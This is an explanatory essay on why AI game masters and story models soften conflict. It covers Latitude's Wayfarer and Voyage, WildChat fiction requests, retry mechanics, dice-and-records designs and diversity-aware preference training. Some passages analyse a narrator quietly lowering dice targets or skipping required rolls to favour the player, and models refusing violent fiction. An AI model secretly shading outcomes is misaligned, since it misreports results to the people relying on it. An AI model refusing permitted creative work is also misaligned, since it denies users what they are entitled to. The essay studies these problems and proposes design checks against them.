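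None of this tests Latitude's explanation. Wayfarer 12B started from a base model, so it had no preference training to reverse. A larger version started from a finished assistant, Meta's Llama 3.3, and Latitude's *Wayfarer-Large-70B-Llama-3.3* describes training it on equal parts text adventures, role-play and ordinary instructions. The company found the instructions critical because they sharpened the contrast between fiction and assistance and made the fiction darker. If so, developers can make an assistant's stories much harsher with example responses alone. But enough grim examples would probably make any model's stories grim, regardless of why they were gentle before.

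Harbinger, a later model, fits less well with the theory that preference training causes softness. Latitude trained this successor to Wayfarer on similar adventures, then applied DPO using data on users' preferences. It reports that this made the stories more coherent while preserving Harbinger's "unforgiving essence". Preference training may therefore leave a narrator harsh if the people whose preferences it uses like harsh stories. However, Latitude gives no death rates from before and after DPO, so it could be wrong about how much harshness survived.

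A pessimistic model can also be unfair. In Latitude's sample exchange for Wayfarer, the player peers into the darkness, and the model replies that a grue has eaten them and the game is over. This is a joke about *Zork*, where grues live in the dark, but *Zork* warns players that a grue is likely to eat them. Without the warning, the death isn't a meaningful failure, because the player had no reason to do anything else. The training stories were also too short to teach much about lasting harm, since a broken leg in one of them could matter for a few thousand words at most.

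Wayfarer 2 followed in August 2025, according to the model host Featherless' listing, *LatitudeGames/Wayfarer-2-12B* (2025). The new version tells stories more slowly and writes longer, more detailed replies. Latitude's *Wayfarer-2-12B* says that death is now a distinct possibility for all characters, not only the player's. This suggests that the first version was harder on the player's character than on others, which is also a bias, but in the opposite direction. Latitude also changed the training mix, adding role-play transcripts balanced for sentiment.

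### How much players like it

Latitude writes that players reacted to the first Wayfarer even more positively than it expected, and that those who tried the 70-billion-parameter version, Wayfarer Large, were "obsessed" and sent in an endless stream of memes. Wayfarer Large requires a subscription, so this is partly advertising. Memes also come from fans, and a player who went back to a gentler model after dying would probably not have made any.

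Public usage figures add little. A copy of the download page for Latitude's *Wayfarer 2 12B* from around June 2026 shows 142 downloads in the previous month, and the equivalent page for the first version shows 131. These figures include only people who download the original files to run themselves, so they leave out anyone who plays on *AI Dungeon*'s website.

The company's help pages are more useful, because they list problems that players want to solve. AI Dungeon's *AI Models and their Differences* describes Wayfarer Small 2 as a free model that many paying users choose anyway for its stakes and brutal combat. It also explains that low usage is one of the main reasons for retiring a model. The two current Wayfarer models were still on offer alongside models from 2026, so they presumably have a steady audience. The same page answers questions from players who want more resistance and from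 players who want less:

| Model | What players want to change | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wayfarer Small 2 and Wayfarer Large | Stop it introducing conflict | Remove "dungeon master" from the instructions and add words such as "nonviolent" |
| Harbinger | Tone down dark or mature themes | Ask for a style such as "wholesome" |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Stop characters refuting what the player's character says | Tell it to assume that the player's statements are generally true |
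| Hermes 3 405B | Make it less agreeable and sentimental | Tell it that characters can be cruel and that bad things will happen to all of them |

Under the DeepSeek advice, a guard would tend to believe any lie the player tells. Some players evidently want this at least some of the time. According to the page, even the recommended wording may not work with Wayfarer, because its makers trained it only to be challenging. Latitude also offers Hearthfire, a model for quiet scenes, and suggests spending an hour running a fictional coffee shop with it.

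Latitude almost certainly has better evidence than it publishes. Its simplest option for new players, Dynamic Small, switches between several models that staff choose partly on engagement and retention. The company must therefore know whether people who play with harsher models come back more often, but it keeps the mix of models secret. Even its retention figures would need careful interpretation, because players choose their own models and Wayfarer attracts people who already like danger.

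### Voyage

In April 2026 Latitude launched Voyage, a platform on which players describe a world and then play a role-playing game in it. In *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*, Latitude criticizes AI systems that default to "agreeable improvisation". To address this, Voyage uses a World Engine, which Latitude calls an "impartial Game Master". It is ordinary deterministic software that enforces rules and tracks health, possessions, money, relationships and long-term consequences over thousands of turns.

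Latitude retrained Wayfarer's narrator to write failures, but for Voyage it took the records away from the narrator so that failures would last. Nick Walton, the company's chief executive, defends the Voyage approach in The NFX Podcast's *How AI Is Rewriting Video Games w/ Nick Walton*. He argues that choices matter because a player can leave a place and find it still there a thousand turns later, and that fixed rules give players a way to improve.

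There is little evidence that Latitude's AI adventure game Voyage works. Latitude announced that nearly 60% of early users call it revolutionary, but didn't say how many users there were or what they were asked. GamesBeat's *Latitude launches AI adventure Voyage to kill the scripted RPG* mostly repeats the announcement, and the only doubt it raises is whether such games can compete with conventional ones.

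Walton's favourite session, which lasted from eight in the morning until nine at night, shows why anecdotes don't help much. Playing a fugitive from a tyrant, Walton found an abandoned workshop where a robot tried to kill him. He overrode its defences, and the two became friends. To judge whether the alliance was hard-won or the robot gave up too easily, one would need to know what the override required and what would have happened if it had failed.

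### What people ask a chatbot to write

The best public record of story requests to a general chatbot is WildChat. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the Allen Institute for AI gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to sort 573,453 of the English conversations. They found that 34% included a request for fiction, defined broadly to include role-play. Of those, 49% were fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit, and both shares are probably underestimates.

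Two percent of the fiction users, at most around 200 people given the researchers' estimate of about 10,000 users, account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%.

Heavy users often repeat their opening prompts. Among people with at least two fiction conversations, an average of 42% of opening prompts were repeats or near-repeats of the same user's earlier ones. The figure was 69% for the top 2% of users and 85% for the ten most prolific. One person wrote dozens of versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her mother's forced marriage. Meredith's scarf is magical in only some versions.

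In the Lexington prompts, the user also decides the outcome, specifying that Meredith stops the marriage and her companion solves the murder, and then asks the model for dialogue. This makes the user an author rather than a player, even though the model writes nearly all the sentences. A model that supplies a triumphant ending here is only following instructions.

Studies often mark AI stories down for being predictable, but Gupta and colleagues infer from such cases that people who want romance or erotica may want predictability.

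Users who want familiar stories may still want cruel characters. One user asked GPT-4 for a scene from the game *Persona 4* in which two heroes reveal that they are evil, and listed traits to include, such as "sadistic", "manipulative" and "power-hungry". In GPT-4's scene, the pair walk in arm in arm, surrounded by a dark aura, and announce what a great couple they make. They resemble the loud villains in the Moral RolePlay tests, though the user's prompt was equally unsubtle.

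Repetition is hard to interpret. The most prolific user began almost the same scene thousands of times. In it, a character named Natsuki goes into labour two months early and nobody has a phone. In the reply that Gupta and colleagues reprint, a phone appears, an ambulance comes and the baby is healthy. The user may have enjoyed seeing the crisis resolve slightly differently each time, or may have kept asking because it always resolved too easily. The researchers lean towards enjoyment but say that only talking to users could settle the question.

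People can also keep doing something they don't fully approve of. The researchers quote a Reddit user who described themselves as "extremely addicted" to story generators and wrote that being able to steer scenes towards exactly the right outcome with little effort was "hijacking me". A company that measured only time spent would count this person's use as a success.

The study gives another reason to want a story that doesn't always go the reader's way. Gupta and colleagues borrow the critic Mark McGurl's idea that part of the appeal of fiction is encountering an author's autonomy, which separates a literary work from a free-form fantasy. They worry that readers who generate their own stories with an agreeable model will encounter only themselves. A game master who can refuse a player's plan provides some of the independence those stories lack, even if the player never loses.

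### People missing from each source

Both sources overrepresent enthusiasts. Latitude heard from players who cared enough to complain, and "over and over" doesn't show what share of all players they were. Players who were content with a forgiving narrator had no reason to write in, and some who were bored by it may have left without complaining. The players had also chosen a game called AI Dungeon, so they were more likely than most people to expect monsters that can kill them.

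WildChat, by contrast, underrepresents people who wanted rules, inventories and a chance of dying, because they had better places to play than a plain chat window on a site for machine-learning developers. Gupta and colleagues think its users were unusually technical. They add that free access without an account may have drawn people with low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT and people testing the limits on explicit content. Paying users of character-chat services and most casual players are absent.

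The logs are also old, so users' requests may partly reflect what GPT-3.5 could do. The models' replies averaged 385 words, which made a long campaign hard to run. Someone who asked for a tense mystery and got a cosy one might have stopped asking.

The two sources don't contradict each other, because some people want opposition from a game, others want a scene to come out a certain way, and the same person may want both in one week. Neither Latitude's complaints nor the habits of perhaps 200 heavy users can show what share of players want more danger.

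### Undo and retry

A harsh narrator has less effect when the player can reject what it writes. According to *AI Dungeon*'s manual, Retry produces another version of the latest reply, and the player can choose among the versions from repeated retries. Erase removes the last action, and players can also edit the narrator's text themselves. Another command deletes everything after a chosen point. According to AI Dungeon's *What is “Erase to Here”?*, the company renamed this command after learning that players used the old version to backtrack in the story.

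This works like extra lives. If a leap succeeds with probability $p$ and the player will look at up to $n$ versions, the chance of getting at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the hero has a 50% chance of surviving in each version of a scene, a player who generates three versions has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one in which the hero lives. If the chance is 20%, three versions raise it to 49%. The true effect in *AI Dungeon* is probably smaller, because these figures assume the versions are independent. According to the help pages, the first few retries from most models resemble one another because the program generates them at the same time.

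Players retry to undo a loss, but also to correct the narrator when it forgets their sword or speaks for their character. Gupta and colleagues saw a third use in WildChat, which they call re-rolling, after the habit of restarting a game until the opening is good. The user who wrote about Natsuki seemed to be choosing between drafts more than avoiding defeat, often running one prompt several times and then copying part of a reply into the next prompt, as if finally satisfied with it.

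Retries could also teach a model to be lenient. In 2023, AI Dungeon's developer, Latitude, announced in its *Dataset Publication FAQ* that it planned to release logs from consenting players, including their edits, choices between outputs, and uses of retry and undo. It hoped researchers would use this implicit feedback to train models. If players retried 30% of deaths and 10% of escapes, a model trained to avoid retries would write fewer deaths, even though players had accepted 70% of the deaths in the logs.

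Removing the buttons would be a poor solution, because players need some way to correct the narrator's mistakes. AI Dungeon's guidebook also presents the buttons as part of the appeal, describing the player as both the story's director and its main character. A director may reasonably reshoot a scene, but the player has the same button in both roles and wants different things from a failed leap in each.

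### The 2021 filter dispute

The largest known revolt by *AI Dungeon* players was over surveillance and censorship, not easy victories. The game grew to more than a million players within about six weeks of its launch in late 2019. Bicknell's *Latitude Games* recounts that Latitude introduced an update in April 2021 to block content related to child sexual abuse, and the community turned against the company.

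Players complained that the filter also caught innocent phrases, such as a mention of an "8-year-old laptop", and that staff might read private stories, but few objected to the filter's stated aim. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* reports that Latitude depended on OpenAI, which had given it early access to a more powerful model and promoted the game to show what its technology could do.

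Walton told the NFX podcast that Latitude had been caught between OpenAI and its players. Latitude at first followed the social media model, flagging what people wrote and banning those who broke the rules. Players felt this was a huge invasion of privacy. Latitude eventually stopped policing private play but kept limits on what the AI would generate. Walton says that this took a couple of years and that the community is now very happy. The interviewer, an investor in the company, didn't challenge him on this.

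Players can mistake a content filter for a timid narrator, as with the filters that interrupted fights in ChatRPG. They can also mistake a timid narrator for a filter, in which case turning the filter off may produce bloodier fights that the hero still can't lose.

### Limits on content and leniency about outcomes

Darkness, violence and conflict can easily occur separately, but Latitude's description of Wayfarer treats them as one thing that training has removed. Chess has no gore, yet people lose at it constantly. In a children's adventure, the hero can miss the train and the villain can escape with the letters. A story can also be full of gore while only the hero's enemies are maimed.

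*AI Dungeon*'s advice on the Hermes models also suggests that a model can stop refusing and still be too kind. The models sometimes refuse to continue a violent story, and players can nearly eliminate refusals in the largest version by changing the role it is given. The guide has separate advice for players who find the model too agreeable or sentimental, which starts by telling them to apply the fix for refusals.

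Developers' published rules mostly concern content. Before its October 2026 update, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, banned sexual content involving minors outright. It also restricted erotica and extreme gore, with exceptions for artistic and other suitable contexts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists refusing to engage with fiction among the familiar failures of an overcautious model. A narrator could follow both documents whether it saved every hero or let most of them die.

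Rules for minors are stricter. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025 and gave them guided stories instead. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires regular break reminders for known minors but exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game. In December 2025, OpenAI added guidance to its Model Spec that its models should avoid first-person violent role-play with teenagers, even when it isn't graphic.

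That last rule limits what a game can put at risk, because it seems to cover even an ordinary sword fight. Designers still have plenty of ways to make teenagers feel they could lose, such as races, heists, trials and sinking ships, as long as the model doesn't respond to the ban on violence by letting them win.

### Lines, veils and the X-card

Tabletop players have developed ways to avoid content they don't want while still letting their characters fail. The designer Ron Edwards introduced lines and veils in *Sex & Sorcery* (2003), a supplement to the role-playing game *Sorcerer*. A line marks content that will not appear in the game, while a veil marks content that can happen out of view, as when a film cuts away from a bedroom door.

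Suppose a player puts a veil over torture, and a crime lord captures the hero. The game master can skip to the next morning, when the hero has a broken hand and the crime lord knows where the letters are. The player doesn't have to read about the torture but still faces its consequences. If another player has drawn a line at cruelty to animals, the crime lord can steal the hero's horse instead of killing it, which still leaves the hero on foot.

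Nobody can list every upsetting subject before a game, so John Stavropoulos's X-card gives players a way to deal with the ones they missed. The group puts a card marked with an X on the table. Anyone can touch it without explaining why, and the game master changes the scene to remove whatever is happening. A player could misuse the card to escape a bad roll, but the others at the table would notice, while someone playing alone with an AI has no other players to notice.

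An AI game master could use the same tools, and *AI Dungeon* already lets players write standing instructions. But its suggested keywords "nonviolent" and "slice of life" steer the narrator away from danger as well as blood. A player who wants to avoid only the blood could write that the narrator should never describe wounds in detail, but that the hero can be hurt, robbed or killed.

Erase works roughly like an X-card, except that pressing it doesn't show whether the player disliked the description or the defeat. Two buttons would separate these objections. One would rewrite the scene but keep the recorded injury, and the other would undo the injury too. Players could then remove a gruesome paragraph without healing the character, and a developer who trained on their choices would no longer count every objection to gore as an objection to losing.

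## Ways of restoring risk and conflict

Latitude made its games less forgiving by retraining the narrator for Wayfarer and by moving the records into code for Voyage. Other designers and researchers have tried similar approaches. Some have also had models plan a story before writing it, or changed what preference training rewards. Most wanted consistent rules or more varied fiction, so they rarely measured whether anyone could lose.

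### Dice and records in code

Many language models can call functions, which are pieces of ordinary code that a developer describes to the model in the prompt. *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes an early game master built this way, with GPT-4, for a role-playing game based on the film *Labyrinth*. One function rolled dice, and others changed the game's records, for example by adding an item to a character's inventory.

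In each turn, the model read the conversation, the current records and the list of functions, then chose whether to call a function. Code ran the function and added the result to the conversation. The model could then call another function or narrate. In one example, a player tries to drink a Super Speed potion, but the function blocks the attempt because the character owns only a Super Strength potion.

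The researchers ran 24 scenes under six settings, with GPT-4 also playing the adventurers, and seven people rated the transcripts. These are the average scores for four of the settings:

| Setting | Consistency | Following the rules | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice and record functions | 4.38 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Dice function only | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.33 |
| Record functions only | 3.42 | 3.31 | 3.47 |
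| No functions or stored records | 3.65 | 3.79 | 3.36 |

The full version did best, although its lead over the plain prompt on following the rules was not statistically significant. Dice alone did not make the game master strict. According to one piece of feedback, the dice-only version often allowed unrealistic moves without considering whether they were possible.

Record-keeping was also unreliable. In 30 short tests, the records were correct 42% of the time with both kinds of function, compared with 27% when GPT-4 rewrote them itself. Current models would probably do much better, but this design still relies on the model to determine when an action needs a roll and when a fall causes an injury, and code can't preserve an injury that the model never reports.

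The text adventure *Intra* keeps rooms and locked doors in code, but it has no inventory and doesn't store injuries. It therefore can't use its records to reject a player's claim such as "I gloat after disarming my opponent", and a broken leg would appear only in the log of past events.

The order of the steps also matters. *Intra*'s model has to commit to a difficulty rating before it uses the dice roll. But the roll is in the same prompt, so the model can see it when choosing the rating. A model inclined to help the player could call a climb easy because the roll was low. A stricter program would roll the dice only after getting the rating.

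*Intra* shows each character only what happened in the same room, which might help with weak opponents. If the hero explains the noble reasons for a burglary to a friend elsewhere, a guard won't know them and will have one less excuse for letting the hero go.

In October 2026 the Japanese company SpiralAI began selling a system called SpiralLLM. GameBusiness.jp's *SpiralAI、「AIライザ」開発から生まれた「SpiralLLM」提供開始* (2026) describes it as using several specialised AIs to handle memory, combat rulings, story progress and checks against the original setting. *SpiralAI・佐々木雄一氏が語る「AIゲームマスター」の設計思想* (各務, 2026) reports a talk in which the company's founder, Yuichi Sasaki, gave the example of a player announcing that the enemy dragon has exploded. An ordinary chatbot might accept this and carry on, but SpiralLLM has a separate AI judge the claim. This AI may accept a persuasive claim, and a game's designers can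 decide how strict it should be.

Whether this restores any risk depends on what counts as persuasive. If the player fed the dragon a keg of gunpowder two scenes ago, an explosion is the result of a clever plan. But merely explaining that dragons store flammable gas is no better than the bad physics that led models in the *Call of Cthulhu* test to skip 17% of required rolls. A designer could tell the judge to accept only arguments based on recorded facts.

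Sasaki also said that the system adjusts the difficulty when a player seems likely to stop having fun. This could keep a frustrated beginner playing, but a player who notices the pattern will start to expect help.

SpiralLLM's memory agent looks up the past events relevant to each scene, because summaries can lose small details. Sasaki's example is a promise to visit a cave, which CriticaLLM could not have attached to a square on its map. Looking things up works less well for injuries, because if the player types "I run for the gate", the agent has to identify yesterday's sprained ankle as relevant. It is safer to send the model a list of injuries every turn, as Song and colleagues did with their records.

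### A wall with hidden leniency

Suppose a thief climbs a wall to escape two guards. The rulebook requires a roll of 11 or more on a 20-sided die, which gives a 50% chance of success. If a lenient model quietly lowers the target to 7, the chance rises to 70%.

The extra 20 percentage points come from rolls of 7, 8, 9 and 10. Falls become 40% less common, and the chance of climbing three such walls in a row rises from 12.5% to 34.3%. The player would have trouble noticing, because the lenient game produces an average of 14 successes in 20 climbs, and a fair game produces at least that many about 6% of the time.

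A designer can remove this leniency by having code settle the result first:

1. The author records the wall's target, 11, before play begins.
2. The program shows the player the target and asks whether to climb.
3. Code rolls an 8 and saves it before calling the model.
4. Code applies the consequences that the author listed for a fall. The thief loses three health points and sprains an ankle, which lowers every running or climbing roll by 4 until somebody treats it.
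5. The model receives these facts and describes the fall.

With the lenient target, the 8 would have been a success. Now the model can't change it. But if the model still decides which actions need a roll, all 20 points can return. Suppose it treats two climbs in five as routine and lets them succeed. The overall chance is then

$$0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.7$$

With the 17% rate for bad physics in the *Call of Cthulhu* test, and assuming that every skipped roll means success, the chance is 58.5%. The model can also soften the fall in other ways:

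| What the model still controls | How it can soften the fall | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the climb needs a roll | It calls the climb routine | Code demands a roll at any wall with a target |
| The description | The thief lands in a soft hedge and feels fine | A second model compares the text with the recorded injury |
| The guards | They hear nothing, or believe a feeble excuse | Code decides whether they heard, and stores their orders |
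| New details | An unlocked gate appears beside the wall | The thief can use only exits on the map |
| Later scenes | The thief sprints away | Code applies the penalty to every running roll |

An invented exit like the unlocked gate is the hardest to deal with, because inventing details is much of the reason to use a language model. A program that rejects every exit missing from the map would also reject the drain that an inventive player thinks to look for. One compromise is to let the player search for a drain but require a roll, and bring the guards closer if it fails.

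Code also can't make the writing tense. The narration could accurately report the sprained ankle and the approaching guards and still reassure the reader that everything will turn out well.

### Planning what to withhold

One reason AI stories lack tension is that they give away their endings too soon. Sui and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model plan each story in detail:

1. A program picks a reference story at random, either from *New Yorker* fiction or from a list of well-known short stories. A model divides it into seven beats, or units of action, and notes what happens in each, which technique the author uses and what makes it memorable.
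2. The model adapts the beats to a new idea. For each beat, the plan states its purpose, what the reader learns, what the story holds back, where the tension comes from and how the stakes rise.
3. The model writes the story from the plan.

They tested this on 32 prompts, using their 100-Endings measure of how often another model fails to predict the ending. These are the shares of wrong predictions in the last fifth of the story, where the *New Yorker* average was 0.607:

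| Model | Without a plan | With a plan | Share of the gap to the *New Yorker* closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.137 | 0.340 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.296 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.443 | 41% |

Sui and colleagues write that planning closes roughly half the gap, which is generous even for the best of these results. Averaged over the whole story, however, planning closed about 90% of the gap for Sonnet. Sonnet's stories also stayed uncertain for longer with a plan. They kept 34% of each peak in unpredictability over the next ten stops, compared with 15% without a plan and 52% in the *New Yorker*. Scores on the usual quality rubric did not change significantly.

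The researchers have not yet tested whether the method helps because of its detailed plan or because of the unusual ideas it borrows from the reference story. The method also doesn't guarantee danger, since it produced the bookshop romance that ends with an error in a ledger. It mainly addresses the muted conflict that comes from settling the central question early.

In a game, the player may refuse to follow the plan, so the author can plan facts instead of events. For instance, the author can decide before play that the captain of the guard sells prisoners and save the clues that prove it. Without a saved answer, an AI narrator can mention a strange noise behind a door and decide what made it only when the player looks, which leaves it free to choose something harmless, such as a cat. Saving the answer in advance prevents this, just as saving a roll prevents the narrator from changing the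 result of a climb.

Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, plan the reader's reaction instead of the plot. They fine-tuned a model with 27 billion parameters to read the story so far and predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how suspenseful the next passage would be if a person had written it. A second model writes six versions of the passage, a third scores them, and the program keeps the version closest to the prediction. If the prediction is 70 and the versions score 35, 48, 55, 66, 81 and 90, it keeps the 66. Human stories have quiet scenes, and the method tries to copy those too instead of keeping suspense constant.

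This brought the ups and downs of suspense and humour 12% to 35% closer to those in human stories and stand-up routines than when models wrote unaided. Showing the writing model an example story hardly helped, and fine-tuning it directly on stories reduced coherence by up to 30% in some cases.

GPT-5.4-mini both chose the passages and graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect how that model rates suspense. Its scores broadly agreed with those of ten human readers, but score differences under 10 points did not reliably match differences that people felt. The main measure counts only the best of ten attempts at each story, whereas a player normally sees one.

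This method could undermine the dice in a role-playing game. If the six versions include both a fall and a successful climb, the program will pick whichever outcome has the right amount of drama. A player might then learn that the hero always narrowly escapes. Code should determine the outcome first, so that the six versions differ only in how they describe it.

### Rewarding unusual stories

Developers could also change the preference training that makes a model's stories so alike. Ordinary DPO gives every pair of responses the same weight. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, give a pair more weight when the preferred story is unusual. Their training minimises

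$$-E\left[\delta_w\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred story, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the model in training and the model it started from. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The inner brackets measure how far training has favoured the preferred story over the rejected one. Only the deviation, $\delta_w$, is new to standard DPO. It is the preferred story's average distance in meaning or style from the other stories for the same prompt, and the researchers rescale it for each prompt so that the lowest value is normally 0 and the average is 1.

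Suppose people have written four stories about the thief. She gets over the wall in three, and the guards catch her in the fourth. If the stories are otherwise similar, the fourth gets the largest weight, and the model learns most from the pairs in which readers preferred it.

The stories and preferences came from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from one another's prompts and vote on it. A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, trained this way, wrote stories about as varied in meaning as the human ones. Five of the researchers compared summaries of its stories with summaries of GPT-4o's without knowing which were which. They judged its sets of four stories more diverse every time, and found the best story in its set in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. Its stories were also more diverse than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same data, but the difference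 in quality was not significant.

More variety did not necessarily mean more conflict. One prompt was a line of dialogue asking a new king why he is shaking. All four of GPT-4o's stories were about self-doubt, often with a loving partner offering support. The new method produced stories about a president who can't bring himself to kill and a family that hunts sea spirits. The bloodiest plot, in which a king murders his wife because of a prophecy, came from ordinary DPO. These few examples can't establish a pattern, but the last one shows that a model trained on preferences from Reddit votes can still write about murder.

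*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) changes how preference pairs are chosen. The method generates several responses to a prompt, scores each with a reward model and sets a score threshold. The preferred response is the most unusual one above the threshold, and the rejected response is the least unusual one below it. Standard DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

Methods like these make failure more common only when it is rare to begin with and the reward model scores it high enough to pass the threshold. If the story of the thief's capture passes, its rarity makes it likely to be chosen. If every capture scores too low, the model being trained never learns to write one. If most of the thieves were already ending up in prison, the same method would favour escapes.

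Diversity-preserving training methods may not even make plots more varied. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that models trained with them still converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening. Most studies measure variety by comparing words or overall meaning, and a model could score well on both by writing twenty stories with different heroes who all get into trouble and out of it again. Newer methods may have the same weakness, including the training objective in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which rewards quality and variety of meaning together.

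*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a finished model to include passages that resemble a base model's writing. People rated the resulting text more creative than the ordinary finished model's in 70.3% of cases. The method might restore some hostility, since OLMo's base model wrote more of it than the finished version did, but creativity ratings can't confirm that.

### Training on chosen books

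The most direct remedy is to train a model on better examples. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. This is cheap, with a median cost of $81 per author according to a companion study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025).

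Twenty-eight trained writers and several AI models wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of a given author. The writers then judged pairs of passages, excluding their own, without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and sample excerpts, the writers preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases. After the models were fine-tuned, the writers preferred the AI version in 62%. A group of 131 ordinary readers preferred the AI versions both before and after fine-tuning.

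Everyone in the experiment worked from a detailed description of what had to happen. In one prompt, based on a novel by Ottessa Moshfegh, the narrator repeatedly watches footage of the September 11 attacks, in which she has probably lost a friend. A model with those instructions could not choose a gentler event. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can improve how a model tells a dark story, but not that a model would write one without being told to.

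The design is well suited to studying muted conflict, though, because people and models narrated the same events. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked judges about writing quality and style. Asking them how threatening each version felt would show whether models soften a scene when they can't change its outcome.

Training a model on whole stories could also affect what happens in the stories it writes, as Latitude intended with Wayfarer. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a method that continues a base model's training on creative writing selected for variety of style and narrative, then applies reinforcement learning. Training a game master would require different material, such as long records of play in which characters lose because of their players' decisions and then have to live with the result.

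### Harsh but meaningless failure

All these remedies can be overdone. A developer who measures success by the number of dead characters may replace a game master that always rescues the hero with one that kills at random. By Ely and colleagues' measure, this doesn't help, because a 10% chance of survival creates no more suspense than a 90% chance. The outcome is equally predictable in both cases.

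The overall death rate also doesn't show whether choices matter. Imagine two game masters who each kill 30% of the thieves who climb a high tower. Half the thieves bring a rope. The first game master kills 10% of those with a rope and 50% of those without, while the second kills 30% of both groups. Only the first gives players a reason to look for a rope. A test of a harsh game master should therefore compare what happens to careful and careless players, not just count deaths.

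Some of the remedies could encourage arbitrary deaths. A narrator trained to make endings hard to predict could kill the thief with a falling roof tile, because hardly any of the hundred predictions would mention one. People judging the game might not object. In the *Labyrinth* study, the version without functions was quick to correct players and scored well for following the rules. Song and colleagues note that its quick corrections made it seem strict whether or not they were valid.

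A character's death can also affect the rest of the game less than a smaller loss would. If a thief dies, the player can create another or press Retry, but a thief who survives with a sprained ankle, debts or enemies still has to deal with them. The *Labyrinth* game has a better penalty. Players have 13 hours to reach the centre of the maze and defeat the Goblin King, and each failure moves the clock forward. A mistake at the first gate can therefore make them lose much later, and they can see the time running out.

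A program could also check that a character's death is fair, allowing it only if the log contains an earlier warning, a safer option the player could have taken, and the choice or roll that led to the death. If the warning is missing, the narrator would have to describe the danger and give the player a turn to respond. This check would block some good scenes, such as the unavoidable burial of a brother that moved one player in Bopp and colleagues' study, so writers would need a way to mark such losses in advance.

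## Effects of preference training on other creative work

Developers can tune a model on people's choices between poems, jokes or pictures as well as stories, so the softening of conflict in fiction may be one case of a more general effect. Preference training could change creative work in three ways. It could narrow the range, so that a model asked for a hundred jokes repeats the same five. It could shift the average tone, so that the jokes differ but are all gentle. Or it could favour work that makes a good first impression, so that the jokes are funny once but tiresome by the tenth hearing. The evidence for narrowing is by far the strongest.

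### Predictable players and pleasant poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions on tasks that reward unpredictability. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions gave 7 far too often, as people do. When asked for ten such numbers in a row, they usually repeated none, although truly random lists normally contain repeats.

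In a game of hide and seek, the model picked a hiding place each round, and an opponent with access to the model's probabilities searched the likeliest one. A hider who chose at random would win 85.7% of rounds. The models won these percentages:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.9 | 75.5 |
| Tülu, after SFT | 40.9 | 53.1 |
| Tülu, after DPO | 25.0 | 34.9 |
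| Tülu, finished | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| Meta's own assistant | 43.5 | 31.0 |

The models lost 22 to 26 percentage points in supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to imitate examples, and another 16 to 18 in preference training with DPO. Both stages therefore made the models more predictable. A similarly predictable AI game master might keep putting goblins behind the same door. The effect would be smaller in a real game, since players can't see a model's probabilities, and a designer can avoid it by having code choose the door.

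West and Potts also had the 70-billion-parameter base model and two finished assistants write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared the poems in pairs for originality, pleasantness or which they preferred. They judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant, and they preferred it on only one topic. Its best coffee poem is about adenosine and receptors in the brain, while one assistant's poem calls coffee a soothing friend.

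Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training on such preferences would push a model towards pleasant poems and would not reward originality. But the study was small, with 15 poems and 60 comparisons in each contest, so each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons. West and Potts also left the intermediate versions out of the poetry test, so it can't show whether SFT or preference training made the poems pleasant.

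### Fewer kinds of answer

An earlier experiment helped establish that RLHF reduces variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries of each post. The summaries varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT alone. A third measure of variety, how often the summaries contradicted each other, did not differ meaningfully between the two versions. Initial tests on general instructions also showed no clear difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

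When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, variety fell further. According to Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the ideal solution to preference training, a stronger penalty should preserve more of the starting model's variety. The formula is therefore an unreliable guide to how much variety a real training run will leave.

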